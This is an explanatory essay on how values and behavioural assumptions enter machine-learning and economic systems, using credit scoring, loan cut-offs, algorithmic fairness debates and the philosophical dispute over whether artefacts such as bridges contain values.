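# Values and Behavioural Assumptions Built into Machine-Learning and Economic Systems

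## What does it mean for a system to contain values or assumptions?

A machine-learning system is a computer program that bases its predictions on past examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Lenders use such systems to score applicants, welfare offices to flag claims, and online platforms to order what each user sees. An economic system here means a set of rules for distributing money, goods or work, such as a tax schedule or a loan contract. Its designers also have to guess how people will respond. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about whether the choices behind these systems belong only to the designers or become part of the systems themselves. Consumer lending is a convenient first example because lenders keep records of who repaid and economists have a precise theory of how borrowers and lenders choose.

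At the end of June 2001, an American car-finance company changed how it set loan terms. Its applicants were poor, with an average household income of around $28,000, and most had bad credit records. Almost a third had no bank account, and interest on the loans averaged close to 30 percent a year. Until then, staff at each dealership had asked applicants about their income, work and debts, often without formally recording the answers, and every buyer had to put down at least $600. The company now began running each applicant's credit-bureau file through its own scoring formula. Applicants with good scores had the same minimum down payment as before or a slightly lower one, and could finance newer cars. Those with the worst scores had to put down as much as $1,500.

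*The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) compares the company's records from before and after the change and estimates that profit rose by roughly a thousand dollars per loan, on loans averaging about nine thousand. The comparison covers one firm, and the wider economy slowed in the meantime, but the effect appeared at every dealership and remained after controlling for local economic conditions. Fewer high-risk applicants bought a car, and those who did defaulted less. Low-risk applicants took out larger loans for better cars. In earlier work on the same lender, Adams, Einav and Levin had found that each extra hundred dollars of minimum down payment cut an applicant's chance of buying by two to three percentage points. So some people who would have bought a car under the old terms did not, and by the company's measure that was an improvement.

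### The parts of the system

People made that measure, and much else, before any applicant received a score. The work starts with a *problem* in ordinary words, such as whom to lend to and on what terms. Somebody then has to turn it into a prediction task. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a research agenda on how unfairness enters at each stage of building a system, gives the example of a bank that predicts "creditworthiness" by estimating the probability of a missed payment.

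The *data* come next. For a lender, they are a large spreadsheet with one row per past loan. One column holds the *target*, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict, which is often a stand-in for what the designer cares about. The choice of target can change whether a borrower counts as good or bad. At the car lender, about 35 percent of loans defaulted within a year and fewer than 40 percent were ever repaid in full, so roughly a quarter of borrowers would count as good if the target were "no default in the first year" but bad if it were "repaid in full". The *features* are the columns available for making the prediction, such as income or past delinquencies. Designers can withhold a feature because it is badly measured or because the law forbids its use.

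People use the word "algorithm" for two different things, which *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues, calls the trainer and the screener. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* uses terms closer to the standard ones. A *learning algorithm* is the procedure that takes in the data and searches for the best way to predict the target. A *trained model* is the result, a fixed predictor that turns one applicant's features into a number. The designer has less influence over training than many people suppose. If left-handed borrowers repaid just as often as right-handed ones, a column for handedness would get little or no weight, whatever the programmer thought of left-handed people. Kleinberg and his co-authors conclude that the human choices to worry about are mostly the choices of data, target and available features. After training,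 the builders check the model on a "hold-out" set of cases that were not used to train it.

If a model puts an applicant's chance of default at 22 percent, someone still has to choose the *threshold*, the score at which the answer changes from yes to no. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), Harini Suresh and John Guttag treat this as a separate choice that remains open after the model is finished. The car lender had several cut-offs because its scores set the size of the down payment instead of deciding approval or refusal. The last step is *use*, when a salesperson at a car lot sees the number on a screen while dealing with a customer.

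An *objective* is the quantity that a system is built to maximise or minimise. A lending system usually has two objectives. The learning algorithm minimises prediction error, and the company sets approval thresholds to maximise profit. A model can predict accurately even when people strongly disagree about the profit objective.

### Values and assumptions

Whether any of these parts contains a value depends on what a value is. Boaz Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* compares two definitions. One comes from Joseph Pitt, a philosopher who argues that artefacts contain no values and that only their makers and users have them (the value-neutrality thesis). Pitt defines a value as a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. On this definition, the car lender's executives and customers have values but the scoring formula does not, because a formula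 cannot endorse anything and is at most evidence of what somebody wanted.

Miller's own, wider definition counts as a value anything that serves as a basis for distinguishing states of affairs and ranking some as more desirable than others. A written rule can serve as that basis. Under the lender's schedule of down payments, a year with fewer sales and fewer defaults ranks above a year with more of both if it is more profitable, regardless of how the people who wrote the schedule felt about it. So on Miller's definition, an object can at least be a candidate for holding a value.

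Miller prefers the wider definition partly because Pitt's nearly settles the dispute in advance. It is hard to see how a material thing could hold an endorsement. Miller also argues that people value things they have no urge to act on, such as the beauty of mathematics. A pragmatist like Pitt can deny that this is valuing, so the first argument looks stronger. The wider definition has a problem too, since a thermostat set to 20 degrees might count as containing a value. It also only leaves open the possibility that material things contain values, and whether anyone could find a value by inspecting a design is a further dispute.

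Sterkenburg offers a third view, treating "this algorithm is value-laden" as a claim about the reasons behind its engineers' choices. These can be the reasons that motivated a person or the reasons that would justify the choice. For example, an executive might adopt a score to earn a bonus but correctly defend it as a way of getting better cars to reliable borrowers.

Designers also build in *behavioural assumptions*, which are claims about how people act that must be roughly true for the system to work as planned. The car lender relied on at least two: that applicants with worse scores would repay less often, and that a higher down payment would mainly turn away the people most likely to default. Both held up well. In the first year of scoring, 50.3 percent of borrowers in the best-scoring third repaid in full, compared with 30.5 percent in the worst-scoring third. Buyers who put down only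 the minimum were also markedly worse risks than those who put down more.

A *normative assumption* is a claim about what is good or whose interests count, and a system applies it whether or not anyone has stated it. A company that sets down payments purely to maximise profit counts an applicant's missing out on a car only as a lost sale. Economists would say that its rule gives the applicant a *welfare weight* of zero. A welfare weight is how much a rule counts a benefit to one person relative to the same benefit to another. Repayment records could show that the company's behavioural assumptions were wrong, but not whether zero was the right weight.

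### What "rational" can mean

The behavioural assumption critics most often attribute to economic systems is that people are rational, a word economists use in a technical sense. In the *rational-agent model*, people have consistent preferences and choose whatever gives them the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two basic conditions for consistency. Completeness means that a person can compare any two options. Transitivity means that anyone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A. *Utility* is a number that represents how much an agent prefers an outcome, and the *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

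The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells a 1738 example from Daniel Bernoulli that shows how utility differs from money. A man can keep 9,000 ducats or exchange them for a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket pays 10,000 on average. If nothing has a utility of 0 and 20,000 ducats a utility of 100, the utility of the sure 9,000 is the lowest percentage chance of winning the 20,000 that he would accept in exchange. A pauper might require 80 percent, so the sure sum has a utility of 80 for him. The ticket's expected utility is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so he should keep his money. A rich man might accept 45 percent, which is below 50, so he should take the ticket. Both men choose rationally, although they face the same odds and prizes.

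The theory does not require people to be selfish. It treats a preference for giving to charity over eating out like any other preference. Its numbers also cannot be compared between people. The pauper's 80 and the rich man's 45 are each measured on that man's own scale, so we cannot conclude from them that 9,000 ducats would do the pauper more good. Anyone who wants to weigh one person's gain against another's has to bring in welfare weights from outside the theory.

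A lender observes its customers' choices but not their utilities. Many economists infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called *revealed preference*. Under this approach, a customer who signs for a car loan at 30 percent interest counts as preferring that loan to going without the car, even if he misread the contract.

Saying that a lending system "assumes people are rational" could mean three different things. The assumption may be a description of how borrowers actually choose, in which case evidence can count against it. Ganong and Noel (2023), in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, attribute only 6 percent of defaults by homeowners who owed more than their homes were worth to that shortfall alone. But Loewenstein, Willen and colleagues (2025), in *Is There a Puzzle in Underwater Mortgage Default?*, show that a model of calculating borrowers can also produce very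 few such defaults.

Or the phrase may set a standard of good choice. One defence of transitivity is the "money pump". A person who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will trade A for B, trade B for C, and then pay a little to get A back, so he ends up with what he had at the start but less money. Real people sometimes fall short of this standard, but that does not refute it, because it is a claim about how they ought to choose.

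Finally, expected utility may refer to a rule that the lender itself follows. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) points to this use in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. The program chooses its next action based on expected utility. A company that sets each down payment to yield the highest expected profit makes the same kind of calculation, with profit in place of utility.

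Each of these can hold without the other two. Credit card issuers are a real example of lenders that calculate but don't rely on their customers to do so. Ru and Schoar (2020), in *Do Credit Card Companies Screen for Behavioral Biases?*, studied more than 1.3 million card offers and found that issuers obscured late fees and penalty interest rates through placement, font size and complicated language. Issuers sent such offers more often to less-educated consumers. They also raised the hidden charges when customers' credit risk was lower. Ru and Schoar explain this by the risk that a surprise fee could push a customer into default. The strategy makes most sense if many customers overlook the fees, and it involves no standard for how customers should choose.

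A description of how people behave can apply without a standard for how they should behave, and without any optimisation. A dealer might keep a flat $600 minimum out of habit in a town where every buyer weighs up the odds before signing. The dealer optimises nothing, and one could accept this description of the buyers while denying that people ought to live that way. The standard can also apply without the other two, as at a debt-advice charity that sees people in order of arrival and teaches them to compare the full cost of loans because most of them don't.

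The car lender's score relied on past records continuing to predict later repayment, whether or not borrowers were rational.

### Aims, designs and results

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel distinguishes three kinds of values that arguments about a system can confuse. *Intended* values are those the designers aimed at. *Embodied* values are intended values that the design serves when people use it properly. *Realised* values are those that result in practice. To embody a value, a design must promote it because someone designed it to. A badly made pacemaker does not embody the value of patient well-being, because it fails to promote that value even though its makers intended it to.

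A lending system can fail in the same way. Suppose a bank wants to lend to reliable people whom its loan officers have always turned down, and trains a model on its past loans. The bank has no repayment records for the people it turned down, so the model cannot learn from their outcomes which of them would have repaid. The system may therefore do little to achieve the bank's goal of wider access, even when everyone uses it exactly as instructed.

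A well-designed system can still produce poor results when the assumption it depends on stops holding. Automated underwriting, in which software decides on loan applications, serves the value of accurate selection as long as future applicants resemble past ones. *When Models Fail* (2025) examines car loans during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they did not, and finds that the performance of automated underwriting, measured by later defaults, deteriorated substantially.

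Results can also include something nobody designed for. *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending* reports that scoring brought the profits of different dealerships closer together, although Einav and colleagues had found little evidence of this in the paper's 2009 draft. If headquarters wanted only higher profit, then greater evenness between branches was a realised value that was neither intended nor embodied. On Van de Poel's account, it would be embodied only once the company had redesigned the system, or its instructions for use, with evenness in mind. Some philosophers find this too strict and would drop the requirement of intention, especially where a side effect is harmful and regular. Van de Poel answers that designers who see such harm recur acquire a duty to redesign.

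The distinction also matters in practice because the remedy depends on where the gap lies. If a sound score produces bad loans because dealership staff enter incomes carelessly, the company can retrain the staff without changing the model. If the bank's model cannot identify the reliable people the bank used to refuse, using it more carefully will not help, and the bank has to re-examine the data.

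## What does a lending algorithm take for granted?

A bank's lending data depends on choices that people made before any model existed, such as which loans to call failures and whose records to keep. Each choice rests on an assumption about borrowers or about what matters to the lender. Many of these assumptions are older than machine learning, because lenders have been scoring applicants by formula for more than sixty years.

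### From character to scorecards

Before that, American credit managers judged applicants by the "three Cs". Smith (2025), in *The Gendered Algorithm*, an Oxford thesis on lending apps, lists these as character (honesty and reputation), capacity (employment and experience) and capital (what the applicant owned and owed). Character mattered most. Managers, who thought of their work as an art, guessed at character from an applicant's occupation or neighbourhood, and in the first half of the twentieth century they routinely considered race, gender and marital status.

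In 1958 Bill Fair and Earl Isaac, whose company later gave its name to the FICO score, introduced computerised scoring. They scored an applicant by adding up numbers for items related to the three Cs, each weighted by how well it predicted timely repayment. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), the first users were large retail stores and finance companies. By the end of the 1970s most of the largest American banks and card issuers had scoring systems. Most large British banks were scoring applications by the late 1980s, according to *The Ascent of Credit Scoring* (2017).

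Credit scoring changed what counted as a reason to refuse an applicant. A manager who distrusted an occupation might at least have had an explanation, but the builder of a scorecard needed only a correlation with repayment. Some models used the age of the applicant's car or the first letter of the surname. Fair and Isaac held that any statistically significant variable should be allowed.

At the end of the 1980s, companies began selling scores computed entirely from the files of credit bureaus, which collect repayment records from many lenders. A bank could then buy a score for someone who had never been its customer.

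### Building a score

A lender that builds its own score has to assume, like the car lender, that new applicants will behave like past borrowers with similar records. Loan officers who rely on experience make the same assumption.

The lender then has to define default. *Credit Scores* (2024), which builds a machine-learning model to predict defaults, uses the same target as conventional American scores: falling 90 days or more behind on any debt within the next eight quarters. Under this definition, a borrower who falls 80 days behind and then catches up counts the same as one who never missed a payment, and so does one who first defaults in the third year. Including any debt treats reliability as a trait of the person, so a neglected credit card counts against someone who has never been late with a car payment. The target also leaves out how much money the lender made or lost.

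Definitions of good and bad accounts differ between banks, especially between those that serve low-risk ("prime") and high-risk ("subprime") customers, according to *Scoring and Modeling* (2024). This is a manual chapter, with text dating from 2007, for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many American banks. A bank may also use one definition of a bad loan for scoring and another for its accounting.

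Next the lender needs past cases. The FDIC gives a usual minimum of 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. Since most people repay, builders often include more delinquent accounts than a random sample would contain. They also must assume that the people in the sample resemble the people they will score, so the FDIC warns banks not to rely on a model built on prime borrowers when they lend to subprime ones.

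Lenders have no repayment records for the applicants they rejected. They fill the gap with *reject inference*, which assigns rejected applicants the outcomes they might have had. Suppose 1,000 past applicants had similar records, and the bank accepted 600 of them, of whom 60, or 10 percent, defaulted. If the model's builders assume that the 400 rejected applicants would have defaulted at the same rate, they estimate a risk of 10 percent for everyone with such a record. But the loan officers may have seen warning signs that were never recorded in the file. If the builders assume that the rejected applicants were twice as risky, they add 80 defaults instead of 40, and the estimate rises to 14 percent. The repayment records can't show which assumption is right, because they cover only the accepted applicants.

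A lender could find out whether rejected applicants would repay by lending to some of them. The FDIC says that doing so merely to improve a model would be too expensive and potentially harmful. But several companies in Smith's study do something similar, making small loans largely at random, seeing who repays, and training their models on the results. Keeping the loans small limits how much the company loses in collecting this data, but borrowers who default are also harmed.

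Builders next choose the model's features, mainly by predictive power and within legal limits on features such as race and sex. A credit file can yield hundreds of features, and a typical model keeps between eight and fifteen. Some builders exclude more than the law requires. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) presents two example scorecards built from a public dataset of 150,000 cases. Their builders discard age and number of dependents at the outset "for ethical reasons", a decision they could not have derived from repayment records.

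Other choices about features rest on guesses about behaviour. When somebody applies for credit, the bureau records an inquiry, and people with many recent inquiries tend to be worse risks. But a buyer who compares five car loans also generates five inquiries. Scoring companies therefore count similar inquiries made within about two weeks as one, assuming that the applicant is comparing loans and does not urgently need cash. Modellers also have to guess when data are missing. If a card company does not report a customer's credit limit, a model may use the customer's highest past balance instead. That can make the customer look closer to the limit than he is, and lower his score.

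The standard way to turn features into a score is *logistic regression*, which works with odds. A default risk of 10 percent means odds of nine to one in favour of repayment. Each feature multiplies the odds by a factor. A long credit history might double them to eighteen to one, a risk of about 5 percent, while a recent missed payment might halve them to 4.5 to one, a risk of about 18 percent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a lender can print the result as a table of points to add up. An applicant with both the long history and the missed payment is back at 10 percent. Adding points assumes that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Loan officers often used hurdles instead, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income, and could reject anyone who failed a single one.

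Finally, a score by itself only ranks people, so the lender has to convert it into a probability of default by checking how often past borrowers with that score defaulted. In Fair Isaac figures cited by the Federal Reserve Board, about 40 percent of new accounts went bad among people with FICO scores below 520, compared with less than 1 percent among those with scores of 760 or more. These rates can change with the economy, and developers usually re-estimate their models every couple of years.

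### Prediction without a theory of default

A learned score doesn't require the lender to say why people default. One borrower may stop paying because he lost his job, and another because she worked out that she would be better off, but both appear in the data as a missed payment. The car lender's score could therefore work whether or not its borrowers were rational.

Between August 2023 and February 2024, Smith interviewed 25 company leaders, data scientists, investors and research partners involved with apps that use phone data to make lending decisions in poorer countries. One interviewee reported that customers with more than twelve finance apps on their phones were over twice as risky as those with fewer than five, and that people who took unusually many selfies were worse at repaying. The interviewee suggested vanity as a possible reason for the selfie pattern, but the company made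 no real attempt to explain the features it used and was content to "leave it to the machine".

Many of the same people did have a theory, though. Interviewees across the companies divided creditworthiness into the ability and the willingness to repay, and willingness is close to what credit managers used to call character. One company calculates an "integrity coefficient" from a questionnaire. Another estimates about twenty traits, including reliability and consistency, from phone data and a game-like app. These builders use the theory to decide what to measure, then use the learning algorithm to test whether the measurements predict anything.

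Builders with no records have to rely much more on theory. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) reports on nine months of fieldwork among start-ups, banks and phone companies in Nairobi. A new lender has no repayment history to learn from, so experienced staff write a first scorecard by hand, which one consultant called "expert guesswork".

The guesses can be badly wrong. A start-up that the researchers call Moonshot expected people with a lot of money passing through their accounts to repay loans of about four dollars. In its first experiment, only about 20 percent repaid. A member of the team concluded that such customers borrow from five or six lenders at once and do not mind small penalties. That may be true, but it is also a guess about motives, because the records showed only that high cash flow had failed to predict repayment.

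Sports betting is a more disputed feature. Many Kenyan lenders treat it as a warning sign, but the government's Hustler Fund, set up to lend to people other lenders turned away, ignored betting and account turnover when scoring applicants. An engineering manager at a phone company put the fund's repayment rate at well below 40 percent, compared with about 60 percent for mobile loans generally. However, the fund also promised not to report defaulters to the credit bureaus, so its low repayment rate cannot be attributed to the missing features alone.

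The fraud checks in these Kenyan systems are built on the assumption that borrowers are calculating. Builders at a bank and at Moonshot expected customers to learn what raised their credit limits and to act on it, for example by moving money through an account more often. The bank caps how much such activity can raise a customer's limit. Moonshot also looks for phones that several people have used to apply for loans. Mwesigwa and colleagues point out that sharing a phone is common among rural and low-income Kenyans, the people these lenders say they want to reach.

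Both studies rely heavily on what people said about their own work, and Smith found some interviewees through referrals. The studies are better evidence of how builders explain their choices than of how the models perform. A product manager at a Nairobi bank complained that scorecards with excellent Gini coefficients in testing still led to default rates of 15 to 30 percent. The Gini coefficient is 0 for a model that ranks borrowers no better than chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. The models may have ranked people less well in use than in testing, as the researchers infer. But even a good ranking does not guarantee few defaults, because the number of defaults also depends on who applies and where the lender sets its cut-off.

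### Where the cut-off comes from

Utility maximisation enters with the cut-off. Suppose the lender gains *g* when a borrower repays and loses *L* when a borrower defaults. If an applicant's probability of default is *p*, the expected profit from approval is

(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *L*.

This is positive when *p* is less than *g*/(*g* + *L*). With a gain of 100 and a loss of 900, the cut-off is 100/1,000, or 10 percent. At that risk, nine out of ten borrowers repay, for a total gain of 900, and the tenth defaults, for a loss of 900.

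So far the borrower has a welfare weight of zero, as in the car lender's case. If a default also does the borrower 1,000 worth of harm, through lost property or years of being refused credit, adding this to the lender's loss lowers the cut-off to 100/2,000, or 5 percent. But borrowers also benefit from loans they repay. If that benefit is worth 200, the total gain from a repaid loan is 300 and the cut-off rises to 300/2,200, about 13.6 percent.

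| What counts | Gain if repaid | Loss if default | Approve below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's profit only | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Profit and the borrower's harm | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Profit and the borrower's harm and benefit | 300 | 1,900 | 13.6% |

An applicant with an 8 percent risk gets the loan under the first and third rules but not under the second. One with a 12 percent risk gets it only under the third. The model predicts the same risks under all three rules, which differ only in whose utility they count. The last row gives the borrower and the lender equal welfare weights, and halving the borrower's weight would give a cut-off of 12.5 percent.

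Even a lender that cares only about profit must decide what counts as profit. The FDIC describes managers weighing the revenue from approving more people against the cost of more bad loans, and often considering marketing and customer service too. The Nairobi product manager expected 20 to 30 percent of first-time borrowers to default, but said that those who repaid once usually kept repaying. Such a lender counts future loans as part of *g*. In the example above, lending at a 20 percent risk would break even if a repaid loan were worth 225 instead of 100.

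In *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023) treat the definition of the decision-maker's utility as a value judgement, partly because large organisations pursue several goals at once. They propose that designers also state how a decision benefits or harms the people it affects, which groups to compare, what gives someone a claim to equal consideration, and what distribution would be just. The designers then have to say how much of their own utility they would give up to achieve that distribution.

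### Fairness and "merit"

Many proposals for fair algorithms leave the lender's objective alone and require only that it treat groups alike. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue that this gives the lender's objective too much authority. In their model, a decision-maker chooses whether to approve each person, with *W* = 1 for yes and *W* = 0 for no. *M* stands for the person's "merit", which means whatever the decision-maker cares about, and *c* is the cost of an approval. The decision-maker maximises

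E[*W*(*M* − *c*)],

where E stands for the average over all applicants. Each approval adds *M* − *c* to the total and each refusal adds nothing. Since nobody can observe merit in advance, the decision-maker predicts it from the applicant's features and approves everyone whose predicted merit is above *c*.

The lending example fits this model if *M* is 1 for someone who would repay and 0 for someone who would default. The lender's profit on a loan, 100 or −900, then equals 1,000 × (*M* − 0.9), so *c* is 0.9. The lender approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 90 percent, which is the same as the earlier cut-off of a 10 percent chance of default.

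*Predictive parity*, a popular standard of fairness, requires that approved people have the same average merit in every group. For a lender, this means that approved men and approved women, for example, repay at the same rate. A lender that could predict repayment perfectly would maximise profit by approving everyone who will repay and nobody else. All approved borrowers in every group would then repay, so the lender would satisfy predictive parity even if it approved 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another.

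Real lenders cannot predict perfectly, and a profit-maximising lender may well violate the standard. If most approved applicants in one group have a 2 percent risk of default and most in another have an 8 percent risk, the groups will repay at different rates even though both faced the same cut-off. The result therefore leaves open whether actual lending is fair by this measure, but it shows that a lender could fully meet the standard just by predicting better and pursuing profit, however unequal the groups were to begin with.

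Kasy and Abebe object that fairness standards such as predictive parity accept any inequality that merit can justify. In their example, adapted here to lending, two groups repay at rates of 95 and 92 percent. At first the lender knows only which group an applicant belongs to. Both rates are above its 90 percent cutoff, so everyone gets a loan, and the rule violates predictive parity because the two groups' borrowers repay at different rates. Then the lender learns to predict perfectly and refuses the 5 percent and the 8 percent who would default. The rule now counts as fair because all borrowers in both groups repay. But some applicants no longer get loans, so if a loan benefits whoever gets it, inequality has risen and average welfare has fallen.

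They also object that these standards apply only to what happens inside the algorithm and don't account for how well off people already are. Suppose two equally large groups apply for jobs, and one group starts out richer. Half of each group is productive. A subsidy leads an employer to hire everyone from the poorer group and the productive half of the richer one. This violates predictive parity, since half of the hires from the poorer group are unproductive. If the government ends the subsidy, the employer hires only productive people and the violation disappears. But the unproductive members of the poorer group now have neither a job nor the richer group's initial wealth, and the variance of people's outcomes rises from 3/16 to 1/2.

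Comparisons between groups also don't reveal inequality within them. In another of their examples, merit in one group ranges from 0 to 3, while everyone in the other group has a merit of 1 or 2. The employer hires everybody with a merit of at least 1, so the average merit of those hired is 2 in the first group and 1.5 in the second. When a reform requires the averages to match, the employer complies by no longer hiring the people in the second group whose merit is 1, a quarter of the whole population. Nobody gains a job, and inequality of outcomes increases.

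Kasy and Abebe test the argument on risk scores from Compas, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. They estimate that perfect prediction would satisfy predictive parity but widen the gap in jail time between the top and bottom quarters of defendants from 25 days to about 60. The gap in average jail time between Black and white defendants would stay at about 23 days. Adjusting the scores by race would cut that gap to about 12 days but move the scores further from predictive parity. These estimates assume that the recorded features capture everything that affects both a defendant's score and time in jail, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption. They would rather have auditors measure an algorithm's effect on inequality and ask who chose its objective. They also suggest a way to infer from decisions whose welfare a rule favours.

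### Refusals that protect the borrower

A lender can reply that unprofitable loans are often bad for borrowers too. Chen and Hooker (2022) point out in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* that mortgage defaults are costly for the bank and devastating for home buyers, so accurate prediction serves both. This reply works well against the example of the 95 and 92 percent groups, which rests on the assumption that everyone who gets a loan gains from it. If a default costs the borrower 1,000, then the people the perfect predictor turns away are better off without the loan. Job applicants, however, usually want to be hired whether or not the employer profits. So the complaint that merit excuses inequality is weaker for lending than for hiring, at least when predictions are very good.

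Some evidence suggests that easy credit does this kind of damage. Smith cites research linking over-indebtedness to small loans for people who could not afford to repay them. In Kenya, more than 2.6 million people had negative listings with credit bureaus by 2020, and about 15 percent of them owed less than two dollars. The Kenyan figures also show that the harm of default depends partly on policy, since a two-dollar debt does little damage by itself but a listing can keep someone from borrowing for years.

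With ordinary, imperfect predictions, the reply applies to only some of the refusals. In the same example, the borrower gains 200 from repaying and loses 1,000 from defaulting, and so can expect to benefit as long as the risk of default is below 200/1,200, or about 16.7 percent. The profit-maximising lender refuses loans above a 10 percent risk. At 20 percent, both can expect to lose from the loan, the lender 100 and the borrower 40. At 12 percent, the lender still expects to lose 20 but the borrower can expect to gain 56, so refusing the loan protects only the lender's money.

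Hertweck and colleagues cite earlier work showing that fairness rules can harm the disadvantaged groups they are meant to help if the rules ignore utility. On these numbers, a bank that evened out its approval rates by lending to people with a 20 percent risk of default would leave those people worse off on average. Chen and Hooker prefer to include applicants' utilities in the objective. The bank could then favour poorer applicants, who may gain more from a loan, even if their risk of default is somewhat higher.

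A loan that is profitable for the lender can also be bad for the borrower. If a default cost the borrower 2,000 instead of 1,000, the borrower's break-even risk would be 200/2,200, or about 9.1 percent. The lender would still approve everyone below 10 percent, including people with a risk between 9.1 and 10 percent, whom it could expect the loan to harm.

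## Can the values be read off the design?

The files of a lender with a 10 percent cut-off would contain that number, but probably no line stating that borrowers' losses count for nothing. Joseph Pitt, who defends the value-neutrality thesis, thinks that inspecting an artefact never reveals a value. In his chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014), he imagines the drawing of a road bridge and asks anyone who believes that it contains a value to point to the place. If they point to the arrow marked with the bridge's height, they have pointed to a distance. The drawing also gives the depth of the roadbed, which nobody takes for a value. In the finished bridge, Pitt sees only bricks, stones and pavement.

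### Moses's bridges

Pitt chose a bridge because of a famous case that the political theorist Langdon Winner discussed in 1980. Winner argued that Robert Moses, who planned many of New York's roads and parks, had deliberately built the overpasses on Long Island's parkways too low for buses. Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport would have had trouble reaching the beaches. Few people object to the height of a bridge, whereas an open ban would probably have met political opposition.

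Historians and sociologists have since challenged the story. Winner took his evidence from Robert Caro's biography of Moses. According to Heyndels's *Technology and Neutrality* (2023), Bernward Joerges disputed that evidence in 1999. In the same year, Woolgar and Cooper counted the bridge story among the "urban legends" of their field. The doubts are that Moses may have had other reasons for building the bridges low and that buses may have been able to reach the beaches anyway.

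Many philosophers still use the example anyway. Pitt claims that artefacts *cannot* contain values, and Heyndels points out that a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute that claim. But an event that may never have happened is poor evidence about how easily people can find values in real designs. If anything, the dispute suggests that it is hard, since anyone can measure the bridges and people still disagree about what they were for.

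### Pitt's argument

Miller reconstructs Pitt's argument in three steps:

1. If an artefact contains values in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify them empirically from the artefact.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from artefacts.
3. So artefacts contain either no values or only trivial ones.

Pitt supports the second step partly by asking whose values an object would contain. At his university, the football stadium may mean prestige to the president and a professional career to a player. He uses the word "trivial" because many people contribute to a design. Planners, engineers and managers all make decisions about a bridge, and Pitt thinks every decision involves values. If the bridge contained all of those values, there would be too many to single out any one.

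Many people also work on a scorecard, but some of their decisions constrain the rest. Once a company has decided to set its thresholds for maximum profit, a programmer who would prefer more generous thresholds has little room to set them. So an investigator would have a principled reason to single out profit as the value built into the scorecard.

Miller answers the charge of triviality differently, arguing that artefacts last. Attitudes to race in America changed greatly after Moses's time, but the bridges stayed the same height. The New York subway, with its many staircases and few elevators, would need enormous excavation to become accessible to disabled people. Old software can be nearly as hard to replace, because the people who understood it have left. Similarly, a bank might keep using a rule that ignores borrowers' losses even after its managers have come to care about them.

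Miller objects to Pitt's first step, arguing that a value can be present without anyone noticing it. Some cities divide benches with high bars that stop homeless people from lying down, and most passers-by never think about why the bars are there. Heyndels replies that something hard to notice may still be identifiable. Most people could not tell from a social network's source code whether it boosts the owner's posts, but a skilled programmer might. Pitt needs only somebody to be able to identify the value, so Miller's objection does not refute his first step.

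The second step is weaker. Miller points out that designers sometimes write their values down. For example, autonomy and gender equity are stated aims in the design documents of a game for teaching girls to program. Investigators can also ask why a design might have an odd feature, which is how Winner came to study the bridges. Pitt could object that this is reasoning and not observation, but scientists also need theory to interpret what they observe. Without it, J. J. Thomson could have reported only that something strange happened near charged plates, not that he had discovered the electron.

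According to Heyndels, Pitt mistakenly treats artefacts as mere physical objects. A list of a hammer's dimensions and materials leaves out what the hammer is for and what would make it a bad one. Yet people do find out what things are for. Biologists establish the functions of organs, and historians establish why a patron commissioned a building. Someone who learns that a bench has bars to keep homeless people away has learned something that others can approve or condemn.

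This seems to methodically meet Pitt's demand for empirical evidence, although much of that evidence comes from letters, contracts and records of use rather than from the object itself.

### Miller's test

Under another test that Miller offers, an artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and there is no other reasonable justification for those features. The test works best in extreme cases. For example, the furnaces in Nazi death camps had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and did not keep the ashes of different people apart, a combination that no ordinary crematorium would have had a use for.

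The test is less likely to identify the values in everyday designs, because these designs usually have a second justification. Low bridges may be cheaper than high ones, and bars on a bench can help older people stand up. Miller presents the test as a sufficient condition, so a design that fails it might still embody the value. But a designer with a bad motive can escape the test by also having a good excuse.

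Lenders nearly always have an excuse. If a scorecard gives points for the first letter of an applicant's surname, its builders can say that the letter predicts repayment. The same answer would justify any feature that a learning algorithm finds useful. The test is more useful for the cut-off. A lender might defend refusing everyone above a 10 percent risk of default as a way of protecting borrowers, but in the earlier example borrowers could expect to gain from a loan up to a risk of about 16.7 percent. The excuse therefore fails for applicants whose risk falls between those two figures. An investigator could work this out only by knowing what repayment and default are worth to borrowers, and the lender's code need not record either.

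### Designing for a value

Van de Poel's requirement that a design promote a value because someone designed it to comes from a chapter he wrote with Peter Kroes, also in Kroes and Verbeek's collection. Their main example is a sea dike. Engineers design dikes to keep people safe, and legal standards for dikes are based on safety, so a dike's function can hardly be separated from safety. A bread knife can contribute to health by cutting bread, but nobody designs it for health.

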